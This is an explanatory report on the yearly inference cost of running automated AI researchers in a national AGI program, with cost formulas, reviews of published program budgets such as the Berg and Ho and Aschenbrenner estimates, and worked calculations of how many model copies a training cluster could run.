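# What It Would Cost to Run Automated AI Researchers in a National AGI Program

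## What the bill covers and how to set up the estimate

A national AGI program is a government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. It uses public money and pools computing power that would otherwise stay with separate companies. Building the model is the expense people usually think of, but running the finished model, which is called inference, also costs money. A program might well use its model as an automated AI researcher, a system that does a human AI researcher's job with little or no supervision, and it could run a great many of these at once, day and night. The inference bill is the yearly cost of running these researchers, excluding the experiments they launch.

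The proposal has official standing in the United States. The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress created the commission in 2000, and it reports every year on how trade with China affects U.S. national security. All 12 members voted for the 2024 report.

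The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX Rating", which moves the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders. The commission named no sum, and Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted the lack of any specific funding plan. A cloud contract could pay for running a model as well as training one, so the proposed authority could cover the cost of inference, but it is unclear whether the money would be enough.

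The commission's definition of AGI affects the bill more than its contracting language does. It asks for systems that match or beat people in all cognitive domains and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. AI research is one of those tasks, so a program that reached the commission's goal would by definition have an automated AI researcher, and someone would have to decide how many copies to run.

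*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, gives a more practical description: the US government starts the project, private computing power is consolidated, and investment in computing reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak. The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026 falls well short of that standard, since ABC News describes it as a task force (*President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

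### Why advocates expect the model to do the research

In *The Project*, a chapter of his widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for a government AGI program and predicts that some form of it will exist by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily and their relationship with the Defense Department to resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. His reasons are mostly about security. He argues that a startup cannot keep Chinese intelligence from stealing the model, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful. He envisions a core team of only a few hundred human researchers working beside a trillion-dollar cluster, which makes sense only if the model supplies most of the labor.

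*From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, explains why Aschenbrenner expects it to. He argues that automating AI research is enough, in reply to the common objection to grand AI forecasts that machines will find it hard to do everything. Automated researchers would build better AI, which would then deal with robotics and the other fields that had seemed out of reach. Labor would stop being scarce, because a lab can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a digest of the series, gives his figure as up to 100 million "human-equivalent" researchers, who might achieve a decade's progress in a year. The abstract of a talk he gave, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), gives the figure as hundreds of millions.

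The least certain part of the estimate is whether more researchers would produce proportionally more research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's own staff use AI, warns that as automation advances, the tasks that machines do worst take up more of people's effort and become the bottleneck. It names computing power as another limit. Berg and Ho raise the related problem that scaling up a model requires experiments and trial runs that take time and must be done one after another, however many researchers are available. These limits don't make a copy cheaper to run, but they do affect how many copies are worth paying for. A budget that simply multiplies the price of a copy by the largest number of copies the chips could hold doesn't account for this.

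### Three uses for the same chips

A training run is the computation that produces a model. It has an end date. Berg and Ho, for example, size their national project by what it could train in 100 days. Inference for automated researchers begins once a model is good enough for the job and continues for as long as the research does. Experiment compute is what human or automated researchers use to test ideas, such as in small training runs, comparisons of two methods, and trials of a new design before it is used at full scale.

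The inference bill covers only what the automated researcher itself reads and writes while working. Training and experiments can also involve a model producing text, but that text is counted separately. In reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, the model writes enormous amounts of text, which counts as part of the training run. If an automated researcher launches a test in which another model answers ten thousand questions, the answers count as experiment compute.

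Past spending suggests which categories to include in the estimate, but it doesn't provide a ratio that a budget could use. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2024 spending included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, the last of these spread over several years. The "training" label is misleading, because Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and other research, and a smaller part to the final training runs for released models. Epoch AI also found that final runs were a small share at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The $1.8 billion for inference paid for answering customers. OpenAI had no automated researchers in 2024, so these figures don't include the cost of running them, which a national program would need to estimate.

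The budget should include the cost of the chips that run automated researchers, even if the program bought them years ago, because chips can also move between jobs. Evidence from OpenAI suggests that someone usually wants those chips for other work. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and the following week the share of chips going to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. That shift happened within one kind of training, so it doesn't prove that chips move as smoothly from training to inference.

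### The units

Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 words, or a page and a half of single-spaced type.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Berg and Ho estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Because chips come in many generations, analysts measure them against Nvidia's H100. A newer chip that does the work of two and a half H100s counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the world's AI computing power came to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho's hypothetical project, set at the end of 2027, would have 27 million.

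An H100 has a rated peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, but real workloads never reach it. Utilization is the share of the peak that a workload achieves, and Berg and Ho assume 0.4 for a large training run. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and take about two months to repeat the training of GPT-4. Experiments tend to have lower utilization than final runs, according to Epoch AI, so the same money buys fewer useful operations.

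A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own stream of tasks. Most copies today work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor. A person running four agents at once is therefore running four copies. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

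Duty cycle is the share of time an agent spends generating tokens. The agent spends the rest waiting for a program to finish or an experiment to return results. An agent that writes for 15 minutes of every hour has a duty cycle of 0.25. Duty cycle is easily confused with utilization, which describes the chip rather than the agent. The chip can serve other agents while one waits, so a low duty cycle doesn't necessarily waste hardware.

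### The cost identity

With those units the bill is a product of five terms:

> yearly bill = copies × tokens per second while working × duty cycle × seconds in a year × cost per token

In an example with round, invented numbers, a program runs one million copies. Each writes 100 tokens per second while working and works half the time (a duty cycle of 0.5), so it averages 50 tokens per second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each copy writes about 1.575 billion tokens a year. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, one copy costs $15,750 a year, and the million copies cost $15.75 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026.

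Only the number of seconds is certain. The other four terms are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If each is too low by a factor of two, the true bill is 16 times the estimate. Independent errors partly cancel, and four of them, each a factor of two, typically leave a combined error of about a factor of four. Two careful people can therefore easily reach very different estimates.

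The cost per token already accounts for utilization, so the identity has no separate term for it. Suppose a chip costs $3.60 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens per second in total across all the copies it serves. That is 3.6 million tokens an hour, or $1 per million. If poor utilization halves the output, the cost doubles to $2 per million. This is the cost to whoever runs the chip. A lab's list price, the rate it charges outside customers, also has to cover its other expenses and whatever profit it can get. A government that runs its own cluster would therefore be right to use a different cost per token from one that buys from a lab at list price.

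The identity counts only the tokens an agent writes, but the agent also reads tokens, such as its instructions, the code it is editing, and the output of its last test. Either the cost per written token must include a fair share of the cost of reading, or the estimate needs a second line for tokens read. An estimate that uses only a published price for written tokens will be too low.

A copy can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000. If a copy did exactly as much per hour as a human researcher, it would do the work of 4.4 researchers, and each human year of work would cost about $3,600 in the invented example. Running a million copies is therefore different from matching the work of a million researchers, and a budget should make clear which of the two it covers.

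The terms in the estimate affect one another, so an estimator cannot set them one by one. Generating text faster generally raises the cost per token, because a chip that must answer quickly serves fewer copies at once. Duty cycle depends on the experiments, because copies that queue for chips to run their tests spend more of the day waiting. This waiting lowers the inference bill, but only because the copies do less work.

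### Where automation stands

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines for both in October 2025, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts. According to its own measurements, OpenAI met the first deadline.

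An intern is still far from being a researcher. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system or release it. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In the six months before the September announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Rundown AI reported that agents finished 35 percent of such tasks without human intervention in October, up from 13 percent in March. Some of that gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

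Anthropic also finds a steep rise, using a different measure. Its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Some of the ratings used to calculate the 26 percent figure came from Claude itself. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance was probably the main cause. METR had no controlled experiment to support that judgment, and Anthropic redacted much of the most useful evidence.

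Running time is the statistic closest to the cost identity. OpenAI counts it in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time by one agent. In mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. That is about 25 hours, or one copy running around the clock for each person. By October the average was 5.7, or nearly two copies per person. eWeek points out that such figures measure how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

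The bill for full automation is still a projection. OpenAI can price what its agents use now, but those agents work for people who choose the tasks and step in when something goes wrong. An agent without a supervisor would spend less time waiting for a person and perhaps much more waiting for experiments, so it is hard to say whether its duty cycle would go up or down. The researcher OpenAI describes as its target for March 2028 would also work under human supervision, so a program that bought it would have to pay salaries as well as token costs.

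## Checking whether a published program budget includes the bill

The published cost of a national AGI program is usually a headline figure for the price or size of the computing cluster it would build. Analysts tend to size that cluster for one training run. To find out whether the figure includes the inference bill, a reader has to trace the arithmetic and see what the money buys. Berg and Ho's estimate is the best one to start with because they publish their calculation.

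### What Epoch AI's $244 billion buys

Berg and Ho give four main numbers for an "AI Manhattan Project": $244 billion a year for three years, about 27 million H100-equivalents, 7.4 gigawatts of power, and a 100-day training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. They base the dollar figure on Apollo spending rather than a sum of itemized costs. At the program's peak, the United States spent about 0.8 percent of GDP on NASA, which would be about $244 billion today. NASA's budget paid for rockets, launches, and salaries, whereas Berg and Ho allocate 80 percent of theirs to computing hardware.

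A footnote turns the money into FLOP by multiplying seven factors:

| Step | Factor | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $244 billion | $244 billion |
| Share that goes to hardware | 0.8 | $195 billion a year |
| Three years of purchases, with 30 percent more computing per dollar each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 | $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Computing per dollar of an H100, at 16-bit precision | 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second |
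| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Utilization | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Gain from 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast | 2 | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

Starting from dollars gives 1.2 × 10^29. Berg and Ho get about 3 × 10^29 by starting from chips instead, and their headline of 2 × 10^29 lies between the two. The figure of 27 million H100-equivalents comes from the chip method, which extrapolates Nvidia's sales, works out the US share, and assumes that one project takes over most of those chips, including about $99 billion worth that American companies already had in 2025. The $244 billion a year would buy only about 17 million H100-equivalents, so quoting it alongside the 27 million mixes two estimates. Putting 27 million chips through the last three steps of the table gives 1.9 × 10^29. Berg and Ho don't show how they reached 3 × 10^29.

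The estimate doesn't include the inference bill, and these gaps, which are less than threefold, don't change that. Every factor in the table describes either how many chips the project buys or how much work they do in 100 days. The calculation stops when the run ends, and all three years of spending come before then. Running automated researchers for a year would need money from a later year, which the estimate doesn't cover.

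The only part of the budget that could include some of the running cost is the 20 percent that doesn't go to hardware, about $49 billion a year. Berg and Ho don't itemize it, but they describe hardware as about 80 percent of the total cost of ownership, a term that normally includes electricity and upkeep, so part of the remainder might pay to keep the chips running for a while. They also estimate that the power plants would cost about $8 billion to build, but they give no separate figure for the electricity.

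None of this is an error in the analysis, which estimated how large a training run a national project could manage. It would be a mistake, though, to read its figure of $244 billion a year as the cost of the whole program.

### Aschenbrenner's 2024 table

Berg and Ho compare their result with an older one from *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, another chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Using newer data, they find that a data center of the size expected for 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than Aschenbrenner had estimated. His table extends the growth of the largest training clusters, roughly tenfold every two years, to the end of the decade:

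| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

All the costs are based on the $500 million in the top row, which Aschenbrenner estimates in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100, at $1 an hour each for two to three years would cost between $440 million and $660 million. Buying 10,000 H100-equivalents at $25,000 each would cost $250 million, which he doubles because chips are only about half the cost of a cluster, with the rest going to power, the building, cooling, networking and maintenance staff. Ten thousand such clusters would cost $5 trillion at the same prices. Aschenbrenner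 assumes that computing per dollar will improve by something like 35 percent a year, which brings the 2030 figure down to about $1 trillion, and he calls the numbers very rough.

This method includes some operating costs, because two or three years of rent pays for far more time than one training run needs. Aschenbrenner says the cluster also has to handle trial runs, failed runs and other models, so the spare time isn't set aside for inference. He adds that total investment will be much larger than the figures in his table, because a large fraction of the world's chips will probably go to inference.

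So Aschenbrenner explicitly leaves inference out of the cluster costs. A note in the book edition of *Situational Awareness* gives the example of Meta, which had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters and used the vast majority for inference. He expected inference to become "a strong majority of the GPUs" at other companies too. He covers that demand in a separate projection of world AI investment, which reaches about $2 trillion a year in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. But that money is for running products that customers pay for, and neither projection has a line for automated researchers.

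Later forecasts of the largest cluster are much smaller. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. That price, which covers only the hardware, is about a fifth of Aschenbrenner's for the same year. Two budgets could therefore differ fivefold on the cluster alone, before counting the cost of running the model.

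### Other American proposals

Most other proposals for an AGI program, like the U.S.-China commission's, don't include a budget, and ABC News reported none for the Super Intelligence Force. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects Congress to "appropriate trillions for chips and power", where "power" could mean electricity for inference or new power plants.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue for a public, civilian program modeled on Apollo. They mention $100 billion twice, as what training a model might cost by 2027 and as roughly 0.4 percent of today's GDP, their figure for the yearly cost of both the Manhattan and Apollo programs (Berg and Ho put Apollo's peak at twice that). They give no budget for the program they want, which would bring AI into education, health care, government and cyber defense. That would mean running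 models for the public on an enormous scale, in addition to any automated researchers, and they don't estimate that cost either.

A proposal can also anticipate an automated workforce but state its needs as the size of a data center. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) expect AI research to soon be "mostly or entirely automated, with millions of AI agents" doing the work. They warn that the country may need to start building a highly secure, gigawatt-scale data center within months. A one-gigawatt site would hold about a million H100-equivalents, by Aschenbrenner's rule of thumb of one kilowatt each. Whether those could run millions of agents depends on how many copies each chip can serve.

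The Genesis Mission has budget documents. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, and it began at the Department of Energy. Its purpose is narrower than AGI, so it would be unfair to fault its budget for leaving out a workforce of automated AI researchers. But the government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, calls it the flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative, and people looking for the price of an American superintelligence program may well use its figures.

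The largest figure comes from a July 2026 White House release, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*. More than 15 agencies are contributing research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The release doesn't divide the $5 billion among these contributions or give a separate figure for computing, let alone inference. Some of the projects will clearly need inference. One would use AI agents to help design, test and certify weapon components, and another would use them to analyze more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft.

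The Department of Energy's request for fiscal year 2027 comes closer to answering the question because it mentions operating costs, which the cluster estimates mostly fold into a general allowance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, its justification to Congress, the department asks for $1.2 billion for a new office that would oversee the Genesis Mission. The money would buy supercomputers and equipment and support the "facility operations of new supercomputers at the labs", but the funding table has a single row for the whole amount. According to the White House budget for 2027, the money would support seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, an average of about $170 million each. The budget line would look the same whether a laboratory used such a machine to train models, run agents or simulate materials.

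The department also publishes a table of all its AI spending, the *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Crosscut*, but the table sorts the money by office and program. Someone who wanted to know the share spent on inference would have to ask each office how it uses its computers.

Adding up Genesis figures from different announcements risks counting the same money twice. FedScoop reports a funding call of more than $293 million and an earlier $320 million investment, and the $5 billion may include some of this money. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, traces most of the mission's funding to the department's regular annual appropriations, including work that its Office of Science already paid for. When IFP wrote, the House of Representatives had signaled that it wouldn't provide the extra $1.2 billion, and the Senate was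 still deliberating. A request like this shows what an administration wants to buy, but Congress may not fund it.

### Why the cost drops out

People who estimate cluster sizes mostly want to compare future models with past ones, and the size of the training run is the easiest way to do it. Berg and Ho report that their project's run would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, also converts chips into a single run, turning a range of 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents into 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP, or 5,000 to 300,000 times GPT-4. The cost of inference depends on how many copies the program decides to run and for how long, and an analyst who only wants to know how big the next model could be has no reason to guess at either.

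The accounting method also affects whether a budget includes the bill. A program buys its chips once but pays for inference year after year. Counting the purchase price of the chips gives a very different answer from counting their rental price, even for training. *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates that GPT-4 cost about half a billion dollars as an investment, but that renting the same hardware for just the final run would have cost about $60 million. Aschenbrenner objects to rental figures because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months, and he is surely right for a program that has to build its own cluster. But once the full purchase price is in the budget, it is easy to treat everything the chips do afterward as free. Counting by the hour would mean charging the automated researchers for every hour of chip time they used.

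Some authors also expect the same chips to both train and run the models. Aschenbrenner thinks a cluster of $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI, and he suggests companies might "train and run superintelligence on" the trillion-dollar cluster. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, his millions of automated researchers run on the "inference GPU fleets" that will exist by then, which somebody will already have bought for another purpose. Berg and Ho don't discuss what happens to their cluster after the training run.

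### How far reuse justifies the omission

The reuse argument is a good one. When Berg and Ho's training run ends, the project still has its 27 million H100-equivalents and can run automated researchers on them without buying more. New spending would go mostly to electricity, repairs and staff. Drawing 7.4 gigawatts for a year uses about 65 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $5 billion at an assumed 8 cents each. The 7.4 gigawatts assumes a utilization of 0.4. By the same method, chips at full load would draw two and a half times as much, and the electricity would cost about $13 billion. Either amount is small compared with $244 billion a year. If Congress only wants to know how much more cash the program will need in the year after the run, leaving out the cost of the chips is reasonable.

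But a chip that is running an automated researcher can't also train a model or run an experiment. Suppose the program gives half of its cluster to automated researchers. Its next 100-day training run would then either shrink by half, to about 10^29 FLOP, or take 200 days. To avoid that, the program would have to replace the 13.5 million H100-equivalents it gave up. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, an H100-equivalent costs about $27,000 in the third year, or $34,000 with non-hardware costs, so the replacements would cost roughly $450 billion, which is a better measure of what the researchers cost than the electricity bill.

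The loss matters if the program has other uses for its chips. That seems likely, because the better models that automated researchers are meant to produce will need their own experiments and training runs. If the program has already trained its last model, the loss is small.

Reuse also works only while the chips last. To value the hardware already in the United States, Berg and Ho assume that chips lose all their value over four years. On the same schedule, their project's roughly $586 billion of hardware would lose about $146 billion in value each year once it was all in place. The chips from the first year would need replacing soon after the run, and a program that planned to run its automated researchers for five or ten years would have to buy most of its cluster again.

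The argument is weakest when the chips belong to someone else. Aschenbrenner's inference fleets would be busy serving customers, and so would many of the chips that Berg and Ho's project takes over. The government would have to pay the owners or force them to hand the chips over, and forcing them would only shift the cost to the companies and their customers.

### Questions to put to a program budget

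- What does the headline figure buy? If the answer is a number of FLOP or the size of one training run, the inference bill is almost certainly missing.
- In which year does the funding end, and when does the program expect a model that can do research? Funding that ends with the training run can't pay for the researchers.
- How many copies will run, and for how many hours a year? Without both numbers nobody can check an inference estimate, even if the budget has one.
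- If there is a line for operations, how much of it is for automated researchers, and how much for training, experiments and other users?
- If the researchers will run on reused chips, which training runs or experiments will the program shrink or delay, and what would it cost to buy enough chips to avoid that?
- Who owns the chips, and what will the program pay for their use?
- When will the chips need replacing, and does the budget extend that far?
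- How much of the money is new, and how much of it has Congress actually approved?

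## Counting the researchers a training cluster could run

Three numbers are enough to estimate roughly how many copies of a model could run on the cluster that trained it: how many tokens the model processed in training, how long the training took, and how fast each copy should generate tokens.

### The formula

A language model contains many adjustable values called parameters. To process a token, the chips multiply each parameter by another number and add the result to a running sum, which is two floating-point operations (FLOP). A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP to write one token. Training takes about 4N more FLOP per token because the chips also work out how every parameter should change, so a training run on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes this as the common approximation for models that use every parameter on every token.

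If the run lasts T seconds, the cluster performs 6ND/T FLOP per second. Dividing by the cost of writing one token gives the cluster's output:

> tokens per second = (6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T

The model's size cancels out of the calculation. A cluster that trains a model on D tokens in T seconds processes D/T tokens a second. Generating a token takes a third as much computation as training on one, so the same chips can generate 3D/T tokens a second. Dividing that by the number of tokens one copy generates per second gives the number of copies the cluster can run. Lukas Finnveden, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, derived the same result in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023).

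The formula holds if the chips run at the same utilization and numerical precision when generating tokens as in training. It also leaves out attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) counts attention separately and applies the factor of six only to operations that involve parameters. Attention takes more compute as the context gets longer, so an agent with a large codebase in its context would need more than 2N FLOP per token.

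### A worked example

Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project would train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Berg and Ho don't say how many tokens the model would process, so this example has to assume a number. The usual assumption is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind found made the best use of a fixed amount of training compute when it developed its Chinchilla model in 2022.

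| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 6 × N × 20N = 2 × 10^29 | 40.8 trillion |
| Training tokens (D) | 20 × 40.8 trillion | 816 trillion |
| Length of the run (T) | 100 × 86,400 seconds | 8.64 million seconds |
| Output at 40 percent utilization | 3 × 816 trillion ÷ 8.64 million | 283 million tokens per second |
| Copies at 35 tokens per second each | 283 million ÷ 35 | 8.1 million |
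| Copies at 10 percent utilization | 8.1 million ÷ 4 | 2 million |
| Yearly cost per copy, if the fleet costs $244 billion a year | $244 billion ÷ 8.1 million or 2 million | $30,000 to $120,000 |

A calculation that doesn't use the formula gives the same result. *Counting AGIs*, an essay that compares several estimates of this kind, converts a training run of the same size and length into 2.31 × 10^22 FLOP per second. A model with 40.8 trillion parameters needs 8.16 × 10^13 FLOP per token. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 283 million tokens per second.

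The speed of 35 tokens per second is the middle of the range Finnveden gives for large models in 2023. Choosing a different speed changes the number of copies but not the total output. The utilization is lower because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory when they write text. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, assumes a utilization of 5 to 30 percent for OpenAI's inference. At 5 percent, the example's cluster would run only a million copies, at about $240,000 each.

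The last row of the table is the weakest. The $244 billion is one year's share of a three-year, $732 billion building budget, so using it as the finished cluster's yearly cost assumes that the whole cluster wears out in three years. If it lasts four, the cluster costs $183 billion a year, and each copy costs about $23,000 to $90,000 a year.

There is also a mismatch with the opposite effect, because that budget alone would pay for a run of only 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. That gives about 6.3 million copies at 40 percent utilization, or 1.6 million at 10 percent. Each copy would cost $39,000 to $156,000 with the three-year lifetime.

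These figures assume that every copy generates tokens continuously. If each copy did so only half the time (a duty cycle of 0.5), the cluster could support twice as many copies at half the cost each, as long as it served other copies while some were waiting. The cost per token, which does not depend on the duty cycle, is about $27 per million at 40 percent utilization and $109 per million at 10 percent.

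The 816 trillion training tokens are about 27 times the roughly 30 trillion in a public copy of the web, with duplicates removed, that Aschenbrenner mentions. D counts every token processed, so some of the 816 trillion could be repeated text or text the model generates during reinforcement learning. But if the program ran short of useful data, it would probably train a larger model on fewer tokens. At five tokens per parameter, the same training compute would produce a model twice as large, and the cluster could run half as many copies.

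### Why a larger run means more copies

A cluster that trains a larger model can run more copies of it, even though each copy needs more computation. Under the Chinchilla ratio, a model with ten times the parameters is trained on ten times as many tokens, which takes 100 times the computation. To finish training in the same number of days, the cluster must be 100 times as powerful. Each copy needs ten times as much computation to run, so the cluster can run ten times as many copies.

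The number of copies therefore grows with the square root of the training budget. So does the cost of each copy, unless chips get cheaper. On the same assumptions, the cluster used for a training run the size of GPT-4's could run about 83,000 copies. Berg and Ho's run is nearly 10,000 times as large and gives about 100 times as many copies, each needing about 100 times as much computation.

Finnveden used this relationship to estimate how many AIs the world could run soon after training the first roughly human-level one. He supposed that a quarter of the world's AI computing power in 2023, or 10^21 FLOP per second, went into training one model for a year. He doubled the compute per token from 2N to 4N FLOP, to allow for 50 percent utilization, and used the Chinchilla ratio. That gives a model with about 11 trillion parameters and a total output of 23 million tokens per second. (One line of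 the post has 16 trillion parameters, but only 11 trillion leads to his answer.) At 50 tokens per second for each copy, he got about 500,000 copies.

*Counting AGIs* describes a similar calculation for GPT-4 by Tom Davidson, a researcher who was also at Open Philanthropy. He estimated that OpenAI's training cluster could generate 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens per second each. He assumed that each of the next two generations would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and calculated 3 million copies for the first and 30 million for the second.

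Another method in *Counting AGIs* shows how much the estimate depends on the number of training tokens. It takes the ratio of GPT-3's training compute to the compute needed to generate one token, and applies it to a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP over 100 days. This gives only about 8,000 to 90,000 human equivalents. In the formula, the ratio is 3D, where D is the number of training tokens, about 300 billion for GPT-3. Holding the ratio fixed therefore assumes that a much larger model would also train on 300 billion tokens, when it would need more than 2,000 times as many under the Chinchilla ratio. *Counting AGIs* calls this its least appealing method.

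Finnveden's main conclusion was that AI would probably overtake human researchers while each token was still worth much less than a second of a researcher's time. Twenty-three million tokens per second is far more than the number of human AI researchers at work in any second, so by the time a token was worth that much, AI would already be doing much more research than people. He expected AI to overtake researchers by thinking at great length, splitting tasks into small pieces, and generating many possible solutions to choose from. If he is right, it may take several of the first useful copies to replace one researcher.

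### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

Aschenbrenner starts from the price of tokens instead of the size of a training run. He assumes tens of millions of A100-equivalents by 2027, each costing about $1 an hour. When he was writing in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo cost about $0.03 per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. At those rates, thirty million chips would generate about a trillion tokens an hour.

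He then assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. At that rate, a trillion tokens an hour matches the thinking of about 170 million people, which he rounds up to 200 million. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves enough to run Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers day and night.

A trillion tokens an hour is 278 million a second, almost the same as the 283 million in the worked example. The match is mostly luck, because the two calculations start from unrelated inputs, but it makes the gap between 8 million and 100 million researchers easy to explain. Aschenbrenner's researcher thinks at 1.7 tokens per second, while a copy in the worked example writes 35. At his rate, the 8.1 million copies would count as 170 million researchers, or 85 million with half the chips set aside. The cost per researcher would fall in proportion, to about $1,600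 for a year's 53 million or so tokens at the GPT-4 Turbo price.

| Estimate | Computing power | Tokens per second | Speed of one copy or person | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | GPT-4's training cluster | 3 million | 10 | 300,000 copies |
| Finnveden | A quarter of the world's AI chips in 2023 | 23 million | 50 | About 500,000 copies |
| Worked example | Cluster for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, at 40 percent utilization | 283 million | 35 | 8.1 million copies |
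| Aschenbrenner | About 30 million A100-equivalents | 278 million | 1.7 | 100 million human equivalents, using half the chips |

Aschenbrenner's count also depends on the price per token staying roughly the same as models improve. Under the Chinchilla ratio, the price should rise because larger models cost more to run. He expects better algorithms to cancel the increase, and he points out that GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 did when it came out. He acknowledges that methods that make training cheaper don't always make inference cheaper, and he regards the exact number of researchers as much less important than showing that it could be very large. That is reasonable for his argument, but budgeting requires a more precise estimate.

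Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 tokens a minute is even harder to defend as a measure of research. It is a rough guess at the speed of a person's internal monologue, and it treats a token from the model as equal to a token of human thought. Epoch AI instead looked at software tasks that take a person an hour, and found that GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on them. At that rate, the worked example's cluster could do the work of only about 1 million to 10 million people at once, even though its output is slightly higher than that of Aschenbrenner's cluster.

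Aschenbrenner also thinks the program could run fewer, faster copies. He cites an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that one copy running k² times as fast can replace k³ ordinary copies. With k equal to 5, the chips that run 125 ordinary copies would instead run one copy 25 times as fast. Total output would fall to a fifth, so each unit of work would cost five times as much. A program might accept that for work that must be done in sequence.

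### Smaller models, sparse models and longer thinking

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token, so the worked example's model, with 40.8 trillion, would be at least 136 times as large. OpenAI therefore gets far more tokens from each chip. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models and that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second. That is more than three quarters of the worked example's output, from less than a fiftieth of the 27 million H100-equivalents in Berg and Ho's project.

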